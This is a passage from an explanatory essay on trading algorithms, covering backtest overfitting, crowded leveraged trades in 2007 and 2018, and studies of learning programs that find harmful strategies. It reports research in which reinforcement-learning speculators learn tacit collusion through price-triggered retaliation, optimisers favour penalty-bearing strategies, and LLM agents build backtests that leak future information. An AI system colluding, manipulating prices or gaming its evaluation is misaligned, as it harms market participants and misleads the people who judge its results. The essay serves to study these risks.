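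The better measure fixes the formula, but it still can't account for a crash that isn't in the data. In the calm ten-year histories, it also rises with leverage, from about 12 percent to 17 percent at a leverage of 1.5. To account for a crash, investors would have to ask what the fund holds and how it would have fared in 1987 or 2008.

Liu classes 47 percent of the marketed strategies as ones that collect a steady income or lose heavily when markets move sharply. Many clients knowingly accept that risk and get a fair reward for it, so the figure doesn't measure deception. Still, these strategies can tempt managers, because a manager who collects fees every year keeps those from the calm years even if the fund later collapses, as some funds that bet on low volatility did in 2018.

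Selling crash insurance is a more serious misalignment failure than overfitting. An overfitted strategy soon disappoints its owner, but a strategy that sells crash insurance looks better the longer markets stay calm, which encourages its owner to give it more money.

### What a holdout can and can't do

Researchers usually guard against overfitting with a holdout, a stretch of data they keep out of the search and use only for a final test. This works well when they test one strategy on it once. The best of 1,000 unskilled strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero on the holdout, however well it did in the search.

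A holdout offers less protection each time a team uses it. If a team tests 20 strategies with no skill on a one-year holdout and keeps the best, that strategy's expected score is about 1.9. Bailey and colleagues object that the holdout method does not account for the number of trials, and Witzany (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting*, warns that a holdout becomes unreliable when researchers select strategies by their results on it.

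Researchers also remember history. Someone who designs a strategy today knows that bank shares collapsed in 2008, even if the computer's search excludes that year. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who avoided this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results six months later. Nobody could have searched those six months of data in advance, but such a short record is very weak evidence of skill.

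*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* presents a method that uses the data more thoroughly. Researchers cut the history into, say, 16 blocks and consider every way of putting eight in one half and eight in the other, which gives 12,870 splits. For each split, they find the strategy that did best in one half and see how it ranks in the other. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks below the median in the other half. For strategies without skill, it should be around 50 percent. *Backtesting and Validation*, a teaching text, says to reject the strategy if the probability is above 5 percent.

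This method evaluates the whole search, not just the winning strategy, so it requires a record of every strategy the team tried. Its 12,870 splits are all rearrangements of the same history. If that history contains no crash, or if the market later changes in a new way, none of the splits will test the strategies under those conditions.

### Machines that search without tiring

Language models can now write and revise trading strategies, so each trial takes little effort. But in the simple model, going from a thousand trials to a million raises the expected best one-year Sharpe ratio only from about 3.3 to 4.9.

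*MadEvolve* (2026) describes language models that improve trading systems through repeated rounds of change and selection. It tests whether its gains are real by comparing them with what luck could produce. If the model made K random changes to a system with a starting profit of P, and profit varied between versions with a standard deviation of σ, luck alone should lift the best result to no more than about P + σ × √(2 ln K). A profit above that level suggests that luck doesn't fully explain the improvement.

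The ceiling assumes that each trial is independent of the others, but an evolving search builds on its earlier winners. A useless rule might have a separate setting for each of 120 months that determines whether to own shares that month. The best of 120 random versions should score about 2.6 standard deviations above average. A search that changes one month at a time and keeps every improvement gets every month right after the same 120 trials, which puts it almost nine standard deviations above average. No sensible designer would allow such a rule, but a language model can add conditions with a similar effect to a program. A gain on the data that guided the search could therefore exceed the ceiling and still be luck.

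*MadEvolve* also tests its systems on a later period that the search didn't use, which is much better evidence. The paper acknowledges that both periods use the same simulator, so a simulator error would inflate the strategy's results in both, and that markets may change afterward.

### Models that remember the test

Language models also undermine backtests because their training data include news and prices from the years on which people want to test them. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) gives the example of a model with training data up to 2025 that trades shares in a simulation of 2010 to 2020. Its training data already cover how Nvidia, Microsoft and Netflix turned out. A firm can check every piece of data it feeds the model and find nothing wrong, because the leak is inside the model. Deflating the score for the number of trials doesn't help either, since even the first trial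 is contaminated.

*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect of hindsight by comparing versions of a model whose training data ends at different dates. The part of a forecast that depended on hindsight earned an extra 40.1 basis points for one model and 26.4 for another, and both results were very unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Training a separate model for each date, as *DatedGPT* does, removes the leak at its source. But it takes a new training run every time, and these models learn from about 100 billion word fragments each, far less than leading models do.
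- *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* leaves the model as it is. It prompts the model to reveal what it remembers, then subtracts that influence as the model writes its answer.
- Some tests hide company names and dates, according to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026). A model might still recognise a famous crash from the prices, and without names it can't use knowledge that a real trader would have.
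- Testing only on events after the model's training data end is the cleanest option. *FinCutBench* (2026) helps to locate that point by asking models about financial facts month by month and finding where their accuracy drops.

Future information can also leak into backtests in more ordinary ways. *Agentic Trading* warns about averages that include later prices and about articles written with hindsight. An agent that gathers its own data and builds its own backtest may introduce such errors unnoticed, and a firm that selects agents by their backtest scores will tend to favour the ones that do. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) therefore uses programs to check what each agent built, and fails any run that used future information. It reports that language models are poor at this check because they flag sound backtests as rigged.

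A model tested only on new data starts with a short record. Even if its true Sharpe ratio is 1, it needs almost four years of results before a standard test can distinguish it from luck with 95 percent confidence. By then its owner will probably have replaced it with a newer model whose training data include those four years.

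## Does competition correct trading systems or make them fail together?

A strategy that did well in backtests by luck will usually perform worse once it trades with real money. Its owner can then shut it down, clients can withdraw their money, and rivals can profit by trading against it. People who trust markets to correct trading systems expect such losses to remove bad strategies before they hurt anyone else.

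But competition may also push firms into the same trades and into more borrowing, as Hall expects of AI traders. Traders call it crowding when many leveraged funds hold similar positions. If one fund has to sell, prices move against the others and may force them to sell too.

### How a good strategy gets crowded

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, studied this process with a simple simulated strategy for US shares. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before, and sells short (sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) those that did better. The position in share i is proportional to

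−(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return),

where N is the number of shares. The purchases and short sales are equal in value, so a rise or fall in the whole market should make little difference. The strategy profits when yesterday's price moves partly reverse. Some of that profit is payment for liquidity, since the strategy buys what other people are in a hurry to sell.

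Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995, 0.57 percent in 1998 and only 0.13 percent in 2007. Meanwhile, the money in hedge funds of this general type grew to more than $160 billion. Up to this point, competition was working as it should, because the profit came from temporary price distortions and rivals were competing it away.

But clients still wanted the old returns. The strategy would have needed leverage of almost 9 in 2007 to match the return it earned in 1998 with leverage of 2. Khandani and Lo inferred this from the fall in returns, because they had no records of how much funds borrowed.

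They also point out that volatility was a poor guide to how much borrowing was safe. Strategies like this one dampen price swings, so volatility falls as more money follows them, which seems to justify more borrowing. This is causal Goodhart, because the funds' own trading weakened the link between volatility and danger.

The funds resembled one another partly because they studied the same price history and often used the same commercial software to measure risk.

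### The second week of August 2007

On Tuesday, August 7, the simulated strategy began to lose heavily, even though broad share indexes rose that day and the next. This table shows Khandani and Lo's returns, and the last two columns apply them to a fund that starts with 100 of capital and 800 of positions, half bought and half sold short.

| Day | Return at a leverage of 2 | Return at a leverage of 8 | Capital if the fund goes back to a leverage of 8 each evening | Capital if it keeps 800 of positions |
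|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | −1.16% | −4.64% | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Wednesday | −2.83% | −11.33% | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| Thursday | −2.86% | −11.43% | 74.9 | 72.6 |
| Friday | +5.92% | +23.67% | 92.6 | 96.3 |

Real funds had a similar week. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds in history lost 5 to 30 percent that month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal curve, nobody would ever see even one such move, so the funds' models of risk were wrong.

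Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that at least one large fund suddenly sold off a portfolio of this kind. It may have needed cash to cover losses on mortgage investments, because funds were then finishing their valuations for a very bad July. Its sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the shares they had sold short. Those funds then cut their positions on Wednesday and Thursday, which Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

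Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this. Prices tend to recover when a forced seller has finished, whereas bad news about the companies would have changed them more permanently. The losses were also worst among companies of intermediate size, where such funds were likely to trade most because the strategy earned little on the largest companies and the smallest were too hard to trade. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing, which fits the idea that crowding had grown since then.

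The evidence is still indirect. Khandani and Lo (2011) reexamined the question using records of individual trades and dated the start earlier. Their simulations suggest that there was a brief unwind on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, and that market makers temporarily withdrew starting on August 8. Outsiders still don't know who sold first, or whether a lender forced them to.

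If the hypothesis is right, the losses were very weak evidence about which strategies were good. Khandani and Lo imagine that many funds buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even ones. This strategy makes no economic sense, but if one large fund had to close its positions, all the others would lose money, just as they would with a sensible strategy. A fund that abandoned its strategy on Thursday evening would have taken the full 25 percent loss and missed the next day's gains, which recovered most of it.

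### Why leverage forces funds to sell

A simpler fund, with no short positions, shows how a modest fall in prices can force a large sale. With 100 of capital and a leverage of 8, it holds 800 of shares and owes 700. If prices fall by 5 percent, the shares are worth 760 and the fund's capital drops to 60. To get back to a leverage of 8, it can hold only 480 of shares, so it has to sell 280, more than a third of what it holds.

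A fund with a leverage of 2 would have to sell only 10 after the same fall. In general, a fund that wants to keep its leverage at L after a price change of r must trade

capital × L × (L − 1) × r,

where a negative answer means selling. Four times the leverage leads to 28 times the forced selling in this example.

These sales affect other funds when many of them hold the same shares. Suppose prices drop by 0.1 percent whenever the similar funds together sell 1 percent of their holdings. At a leverage of 8, a 1 percent fall makes them sell about 7 percent, which lowers prices by another 0.7 percent and causes more sales. For small moves, the total fall comes to about 3.3 percent. At a leverage of 2, it would be 1.1 percent. If the effect of selling on prices were 50 percent larger, each round of sales at a leverage of 8 would be larger than the last, and the fall would stop only when somebody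 else bought.

A fund could avoid selling by letting its leverage rise. In the August table, the fund that kept its 800 in positions finished the week with more money than the one that went back to a leverage of 8 each evening. But the first fund's leverage had reached 11 by Thursday night, and few lenders would have allowed that after three days of such losses.

### Funds that had to buy on February 5, 2018

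In August 2007, nobody outside the funds could see what they held. In February 2018, by contrast, much of the forced trading was predictable.

The VIX is an index that uses option prices to estimate how much the S&P 500 will move over the next month. According to BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled*, many new products before 2018 had let ordinary investors trade volatility, which only professionals could do before. Two popular ones, XIV and SVXY, were designed to return the opposite of the daily move in an index of VIX futures, so they gained when markets stayed calm.

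Suppose such a fund has $100 of capital and is short $100 of VIX futures. If the futures rise by 30 percent, the fund loses $30, which leaves $70 of capital and a short position of $130. To deliver the opposite of the next day's move, it needs a short position of only $70, so it must buy $60 of futures after the price has jumped.

Other funds promised double the index's daily move. A fund of this kind with 100 of capital would hold 200 of futures. After the same rise, it would have 160 of capital and 260 of futures. It would then need 320 of futures, so it would also have to buy 60. The formula for the leveraged hedge fund gives both purchases, with L equal to −1 for the inverse fund and 2 for the doubled one. A rise would therefore make the funds that bet on calm and the funds that bet on turmoil buy futures at the same time.

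The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reconstructed the day in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). The S&P 500 fell by about 4 percent, and the VIX had its largest daily rise since the crash of 1987. The funds usually traded just before 4:15 p.m., when they published their value for the day. From about 3:30, other traders seem to have bid up VIX futures because they knew the funds would have to buy. In one minute, at 4:08, traders exchanged 115,862 contracts, roughly a quarter of the market. XIV lost 84 percent of its value, and its issuer closed it.

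Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen blame the combination of this trading rule and a concentrated market, according to *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, the CFA Institute's summary of their study. The funds held such a large share of VIX futures that their own buying raised the price, which increased the amount they had to buy.

The funds followed the rule they had promised to follow, so by the test from the flash crash, they did not malfunction. Their target was a multiple of the index's move, measured at the close. The surest way to hit it was to trade near the close, when other traders could anticipate their trades.

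In August 2017 the hedge fund firm BlueMountain Capital (2017) calculated that in a shock these funds would have to buy the equivalent of about 110,000 contracts, only a tenth of the million or more that it expected the market to trade that day. The estimate was close to the number of contracts traded at 4:08, although the funds need not have bought all of those. A day's volume was the wrong comparison, because the funds did their buying within a few minutes. As in the flash crash, volume was a poor proxy for liquidity during the shock.

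Investors can reduce or increase such buying by adding or withdrawing money. In the example, if they had added 60 after the inverse fund's loss, its capital would have been 130, its short position would already have been the right size, and it would have bought nothing. If they had withdrawn 20 instead, it would have had to buy 80. *Of Seesaws and Swings* (Pagano, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) finds that investors' flows play a central role in moderating or amplifying this kind of trading.

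### Portfolio insurance as a precedent

This kind of failure doesn't require leverage. In 1987, portfolio insurers showed this when they sold index futures into a falling market. Nicholas Brady's Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) investigated the October crash. One of its members recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that it found $60 billion to $90 billion of shares covered by portfolio insurance. In that member's view, the problem was that the strategy's inventors and imitators had sold it to too many investors. Testing the strategy on past data couldn't reveal this danger, because the data came from a market with few insurers.

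### What the losses corrected

Losses in February 2018 led to a quick and well-aimed correction. XIV disappeared within weeks, and *How XIV imploded* (Barton, 2018) reports that SVXY and a fund that had promised double the index's move both reduced their leverage on February 27. Their new targets were minus one half and one and a half times the daily move, respectively. Under the formula above, either change cuts the forced trading for each dollar of capital by more than 60 percent.

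Traders can also earn money by opposing these funds. *When Passive Funds Affect Prices* finds that this kind of rebalancing was the largest source of gaps between VIX futures prices and their fundamental value. A simple strategy that traded on those gaps would have had a Sharpe ratio of 1.78. That profit should attract traders who push prices back toward fundamental value. On February 5, though, traders could earn more for part of the afternoon by buying ahead of the funds and widening the gap.

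This kind of correction removes a particular product but leaves its design available to anyone else. By July 2026 the same mechanism had appeared in South Korea, in funds that multiplied the daily moves in the shares of two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Goldman Sachs described the country's main share index as a giant self-reinforcing feedback loop, according to Bao Yilong's article *动量崩塌、韩股巨震* (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The exchange had already halted the whole market six times that year, as often as in all the previous years since it introduced such halts in 2000.

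Khandani and Lo expected competition to correct crowding and then recreate it. When a strategy gets too crowded, money leaves it, the remaining funds earn more, and their success draws money back in. They also describe an "arms race" in leverage. All funds would be safer if they agreed to borrow less, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. If two funds use the same strategy and one has four times the leverage, it shows about four times the profit in calm years, before borrowing costs. Clients see the extra profit every month but see the extra danger only in a crash. Competition for clients may therefore move money towards the fund more likely to be forced to sell.

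So losses are much better at correcting a fault in one fund than a fault that its rivals share. If an overfitted strategy makes a fund fall behind other funds, its clients can notice. Comparing funds doesn't reveal a crowded trade in the same way, because the funds in it keep up with each other until they all lose together.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

After August 2007, Khandani and Lo expected the next forced sale of this kind to do less damage, because traders now knew how crowded these trades were. Banks that lend to hedge funds now also regularly provide data on crowding. Goldman Sachs, for instance, sees the positions that funds hold through it and reports totals to clients.

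Its figures show that systematic funds that trade shares lost 3.6 percent between June 22 and July 8, 2026, Bao reports. This was their largest drop since August 2025 and cut their gain for the year from 14.4 to 10.8 percent. They lost another 3.6 percent in October. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* (2026) adds that human stock pickers lost 3.5 percent that month, and that it was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3 percent. Chinese quantitative funds did much worse and lost their gains for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026).

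These losses are small compared with the 5 to 30 percent lost in August 2007, but the comparison makes the recent period look better than it was, because the older figures are for hard-hit funds and most of the newer ones are averages. It is also hard to tell whether funds lost less because they had learned from 2007 or because no large fund had to sell everything in a few days.

There is decent evidence of crowding. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that on three days in 2026, stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8 percent. Goldman had seen no such day between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. In October, the index of market-neutral funds in Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* lost 2.48 percent, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87 percent. Market-neutral funds are supposed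 to be protected from general market falls, so their losses must have come from the particular shares they chose.

However, the shared bet was largely on companies that would benefit from AI, and human investors had made it as readily as programs had. In August 2007, by contrast, the losses at first fell almost entirely on quantitative funds. The recent losses are therefore weaker evidence about automation than about competition among investors in general.

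It is also unclear how much of the selling was forced. In August 2007, the rebound on Friday showed that the selling had been forced. In 2026, the falls continued into November, and hedge funds had their worst week since April 2025 in the week to November 20, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* (2026). That looks more like investors changing their minds about AI companies. Goldman's data also showed funds buying healthcare and property shares while they sold technology, which a fund that urgently needed cash would probably not do.

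Market discipline was at work. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) reports that Millennium, a large fund manager, was withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two outside firms after both lost money. Another manager, Walleye, was returning some of its clients' money after its worst month since March 2020. The main funds at Citadel and D. E. Shaw made money in October. Over many years, money probably tends to move towards better managers. But one bad month is very weak evidence of poor skill, for the same reason that one good year in a backtest is weak evidence of skill. Some of the firms that lose their funding will therefore have been unlucky.

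### Losses that fall on somebody else

Suppose a fund owns $5 billion of a crowded set of shares, and other investors own $95 billion. If the fund's forced sale lowers the price by 2 percent, the holders together lose $2 billion, of which the fund bears about $100 million. The fund has a reason to consider only its own share of that loss when it decides how much to borrow, so even a perfectly rational owner who learns from every loss would take more risk than the holders would choose as a group.

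Some of the $1.9 billion is only a transfer, because whoever buys at the low price gains when it recovers. In August 2007, anyone with spare cash on Thursday could have made a large profit by Friday. The public loses more when the selling spreads or when people have to act on misleading prices. Khandani and Lo think ordinary funds without short positions were also caught in that week's selling, and some of the money at stake may have belonged to pension savers who never chose the risk.

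The effects also spread in February 2018. BIS explains that dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds protected themselves by selling E-mini futures, which pushed share prices down further. The holders of those shares had made no bet on volatility. Within XIV, the losses fell on investors rather than on whoever designed the rule. Its terms protected the issuer by letting it close XIV after a one-day loss of 80 percent or more, leaving investors with what remained. The traders who bought ahead of the funds had no losses to learn from.

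These cases support the idea that competitors can fail together, but give little support to the stronger claim that more capable systems would seek out such failures. None of the funds in August 2007 gained from the collective loss, and their programs weren't trying to cause it. The traders who bought early on February 5 are closer to an example of the stronger claim, because they profited from a forced purchase that their own buying made larger.

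### Records that would settle the question

If investigators had each fund's daily positions and borrowing, the limits its lenders set, and the exact times of its trades, they could see who sold first in August 2007 and whether a lender's demand came before the sale.

They could also measure crowding directly. Suppose a fund owns 1 million shares of a company in which 4 million change hands on a normal day. If it can account for a fifth of the volume without moving the price much, it can sell everything in little more than a day. But if similar funds own 40 million shares between them and all sell at once, they would need 50 days to finish within the same limit. Each fund can calculate its own selling time from its records, but not the group's, because those records don't show what the other funds own.

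With such data for several years, researchers could compare funds with equally good long-run records and see whether those with more crowded positions lost more in a shock. If so, the losses come mainly from holding the same positions as other funds. Researchers could also check what funds did before the shock. Competition corrects crowding if money tends to leave the most crowded trades while markets are still calm, and makes it worse if leverage in those trades keeps rising until someone has to sell.

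Each lender sees only its own clients. Khandani and Lo support a safety board for financial markets, modelled on the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen want the public to know each issuer's share of the market. But full disclosure would let traders see what a fund will have to buy and buy it first, as they did in February 2018. A regulator could instead keep each fund's positions confidential and publish only the totals after a delay. The fund in the example would then learn that it was one of many owners who needed 50 days to get out.

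## Do profit-seeking algorithms find forbidden or harmful methods unaided?

If a trading system searches for profit among many strategies, and some of the most profitable are illegal or harmful, it could settle on one of those without anyone suggesting it, as Hall's imaginary trader Flo does. According to a mathematical argument, this should happen often, and it has happened in some simulations.

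### The unethical optimisation principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, argue that an AI maximising risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective accounts for the cost of doing so. They use "unethical" narrowly, for a strategy that could bring a fine, a boycott or some other penalty if people found out. One example is insurance pricing that exploits customers who are unlikely to shop around.

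Each strategy s has an apparent return A(s), which the AI estimates from data, and a true return

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s),

where C(s) is the expected cost of penalties and Q(s) covers every other error in the estimate. For ethical strategies, C is zero. The AI doesn't know C, so it picks the strategy with the highest A. If the two groups are equally good once penalties are counted, the unethical strategies must look better beforehand, by the average penalty that the AI ignored. Their apparent returns will usually vary more too, because some penalties are larger than others.

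Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p the probability that the AI picks one of them. The unethical odds ratio is

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

A ratio of 1 means the AI is no more likely to pick an unethical strategy than if it chose at random. If the ratio is 10 and 5 percent of the strategies are unethical, the AI picks an unethical one about 35 percent of the time.

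Suppose an AI compares 10,000 strategies, of which 1,000 are unethical. Apparent returns follow a normal curve with the same average in both groups, but the unethical group's spread is 20 percent wider. The best of the 9,000 ethical strategies will be about 3.8 standard deviations above average. With equal spread, the best of the 1,000 unethical strategies would be about 3.2 above, but the wider spread raises that to 3.9. The strategy with the highest apparent return should therefore be unethical slightly more than half the time, and in a simulation by Beale and colleagues it was unethical 54 percent of the time. When they also raised the unethical group's average by half a standard deviation, this rose to 87 percent.

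If returns are normally distributed, the probability of choosing an unethical strategy approaches 1 as the number of strategies searched grows, however small the unethical strategies' advantage in average return or spread.

### Why fat tails change the answer

The result changes if returns follow a power law, as they may in financial markets. The chance that a strategy's return exceeds some high value x is then proportional to x^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. If unethical returns are larger by a factor of 1 + γ, their chance of exceeding x is (1 + γ)^ν times as high, whatever x is. The odds ratio therefore stops growing as the search gets longer, and settles at

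Υ = (1 + γ)^ν.

With a 20 percent wider spread and ν = 12, the ratio is 8.9, so unethical strategies that make up 10 percent of the options make up about 50 percent of the choices. With ν = 3, the ratio is 1.7 and they make up only 16 percent of the choices. A higher average return makes no difference in the limit, because a fixed increase is negligible relative to the largest returns.

Fat tails help because they make luck large enough to put an ethical strategy on top fairly often. The owner then avoids a fine, but only by choosing a strategy that was lucky. The protection also disappears if the unethical strategies have a fatter tail than the ethical ones, because an unethical strategy then nearly always wins a long search.

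The principle depends on several other assumptions. Unethical strategies must have returns that look higher or vary more. When Beale and colleagues removed both advantages, the AI picked unethical strategies about 10 percent of the time, the same as their share of the options. They suggest that a small unethical change could make almost any ethical strategy more profitable. This is plausible, but many forbidden methods are bad ways to make money, and the paper doesn't measure the advantage in a real set of trading strategies. The calculation also treats strategies as independent, although many overlap, as they do in backtesting. The problem also goes away if the owner can estimate the penalties well and subtract them from the score.

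The definition of "unethical" leaves out some of the most serious cases. A strategy that harms the public but will never bring a penalty has a C of zero, so it counts as ethical. Optimization can still favor such a strategy, because any feature that raises apparent returns will be overrepresented among the strategies selected.

This also lets compliance staff look for trouble with less work, by reading the highest-scoring strategies first. In the simulation where the highest-scoring strategy was unethical 87 percent of the time, 39 percent of the top 200 were unethical, so a reviewer who checked those 200 would find around 77 unethical ones without reading the other 9,800.

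### A market with two learning speculators

The principle describes one search by one AI. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put several learning programs in the same simulated market and rewarded each one only for its own trading profit. Each period works as follows:

1. A new asset appears, such as an option that is about to expire. Two speculators learn its true value, and each chooses how much to buy or sell.
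2. A "noise trader" places a random order that has nothing to do with the value.
3. A market maker sees the total of these orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price.
4. Other investors, who ignore news about the value, buy more when the price is low and less when it is high.
5. The asset pays out its true value, and each speculator earns the difference between value and price, multiplied by the quantity it bought.

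To see why the speculators might hold back, suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual and its price rises by $1 for every 120 units they buy in total.

| Units bought by each speculator | Rise in price | Profit of each speculator |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 (each does its best, given what the other does) | 67 cents | $13.33 |
| 30 and 30 (what a cartel would choose) | 50 cents | $15.00 |
| 45 and 30 (one breaks ranks) | 63 cents | $16.88 and $11.25 |

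Two speculators earn more if both hold back, but either can earn still more if it alone stops holding back. Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if the speculators together earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short term by trading differently at the other's expense.

The speculators in the experiment are Q-learning programs, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, x), of how much it will eventually earn from placing order x in situation s. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With the paper's main settings, the table has 46,500 cells. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

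new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation].

Here α is the weight on new experience, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on future profit, set at 0.95. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as training goes on. Nothing in the program represents the other speculator or the idea of an agreement.

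In a market with little noise, the two programs captured about three quarters of the extra profit that a cartel would make, so they earned about 10 percent more than competing speculators would. In the example above, this corresponds to each buying 35 units, which raises the price by 58 cents and leaves a gap of 42 cents between price and true value, instead of 33. A fairly small gain for the speculators can therefore come with a pricing error that is about a quarter larger.

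### Threats triggered by prices

When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the price shows how heavily the speculators traded. Dou and colleagues explain how the programs then learn to collude. Early in training, both trade at random, and large orders look most profitable against a random opponent. Both programs therefore start placing large orders, which reduces their profits, and they lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Eventually, they estimate that small orders will earn more whenever the last price move was moderate. Small orders cause moderate price moves, so this situation keeps recurring.

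After a big price move, though, large orders still have the higher estimate. This works as a deterrent, because a speculator that deviates moves the price sharply and sets off a period of heavy trading that hurts both of them.

The researchers tested this by forcing one program to trade more heavily for a single period. That program earned more and the other one lost. In the next period both traded heavily and earned less than usual, but they soon cut back again. Small disturbances to the price set off no such response, while medium and very large ones set off responses of about the same size. The best evidence that the threat sustained the arrangement is that the extra profit fell to zero when the researchers removed the last price from what the programs could see.

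### Learned over-caution

In a noisy market, the price reveals little about what the other speculator did, so threats can't work. The programs still made extra profit, because of a flaw in how they learn. If a program's large order coincides with a big random order in the same direction, the price moves against the program and it loses heavily. It then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and rarely tries them again, so it never corrects the mistake. If the random order helps instead, the program repeats the trade and soon corrects its overestimate. Both programs therefore become too cautious, and each profits from the other's caution.

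When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily in this market, the other didn't respond. The researchers call the price-triggered threats "artificial intelligence" and the over-caution "artificial stupidity".

Extra profit was highest when noise was very low or very high. More collusion went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors, whichever mechanism produced the collusion. Collusion generally weakened as the number of speculators rose from two to nine.

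More capable systems would probably make over-caution less of a problem. An over-cautious program misses profits, so its owner could earn more with software that learns better, and the other program wouldn't retaliate. Threats are harder to eliminate, because any program that defies them faces retaliation. Dou and colleagues, however, regard over-caution as a general feature of reinforcement learning that persists in sophisticated settings.

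### Would this happen outside a simulation?

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during US trading hours, that would be between three and 8,500 years. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also describes Q-learning as too slow to learn live in real markets. But Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. Their count also overstates the time needed, because they kept every run going until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Other algorithms can learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) attributes Q-learning's slowness to its need to visit every cell of its table many times, and studies algorithms that avoid this by using structure that Q-learning ignores.

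The result might also depend on the programs' settings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes research in which apparent collusion came from programs that had explored too little. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes Q-learning programs that can't learn to punish anyone but still reach high prices through statistical errors. In tests by Dou and colleagues, the extra profits remained when they varied the learning weight and exploration rate widely, and when they replaced the market maker with a learning program. They also note that the market suffers much the same damage whether the cause is threats or over-caution. But the cause affects the remedy, since restricting a program's memory could prevent threats while making over-caution worse.

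I think the more serious problem is that a program trained against copies of itself may have learned only how to collude with those copies.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that nearly all studies of algorithmic collusion use identical algorithms, and most use only two firms, although theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder with more firms. A rival with different software might never carry out the punishment that the threat depends on. Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their speculators different learning weights, but real trading firms' systems differ far more. The experiments would be more realistic if many firms bought the same software or converged on one kind of model, as Hall expects.

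Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, replies that experiments on algorithms avoid a common doubt about experiments on people, because an algorithm doesn't change its behavior in response to being in a laboratory. This answers half of the doubt, since a laboratory market differs from a real one even if the program is the same in both.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from retail pricing, not financial markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, margins rose gradually over a couple of years, about as long as people take to learn to collude in a similar market.

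If the software simply helped each station set better prices, a station should have gained whether or not its neighbour used it, so that explanation fits this pattern poorly. The slow rise also suggests learning. But the researchers had to infer from price changes which stations had adopted the software, and they couldn't see how it worked. Some of it may have followed rules that people wrote to avoid price wars. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a survey in which only 27 percent of the companies that sell repricing software reported that their algorithms learn on their own.

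Petrol stations can also collude more easily than traders could. They sell nearly identical products, compete with the same few neighbours every day and can read one another's prices from the road. A trader in a large share market faces many anonymous rivals and has to guess from the price what they did. So the German evidence makes algorithmic collusion in general more believable, but we can infer little from it about how common collusion is in trading.

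### Programs that learned to manipulate prices

Experiments on manipulation differ in how much of the manipulation the designers built in. They built in nearly all of it in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026), which trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One kind, the "manipulator", received a bonus for every change in its position, as a stand-in for front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders) and wash trading (trading with oneself to create false activity). Its losses came in fewer but longer episodes than the other agents' losses.

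That result shows how a bonus for frequent trading affects a strategy, but it can't show that an agent discovers manipulation, because the researchers wrote the behaviour into the reward. The agents also traded against recorded prices that their orders couldn't move, so they couldn't have manipulated the market. Aldridge and colleagues describe the work as a pilot, based on one training run for each version.

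In a 2016 experiment, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues instead included manipulation among the actions available to their program. It could trade honestly or use methods such as spoofing, and it learned when the dishonest methods were profitable. This is closer to the situation that Beale and colleagues describe, but the program didn't have to invent the methods.

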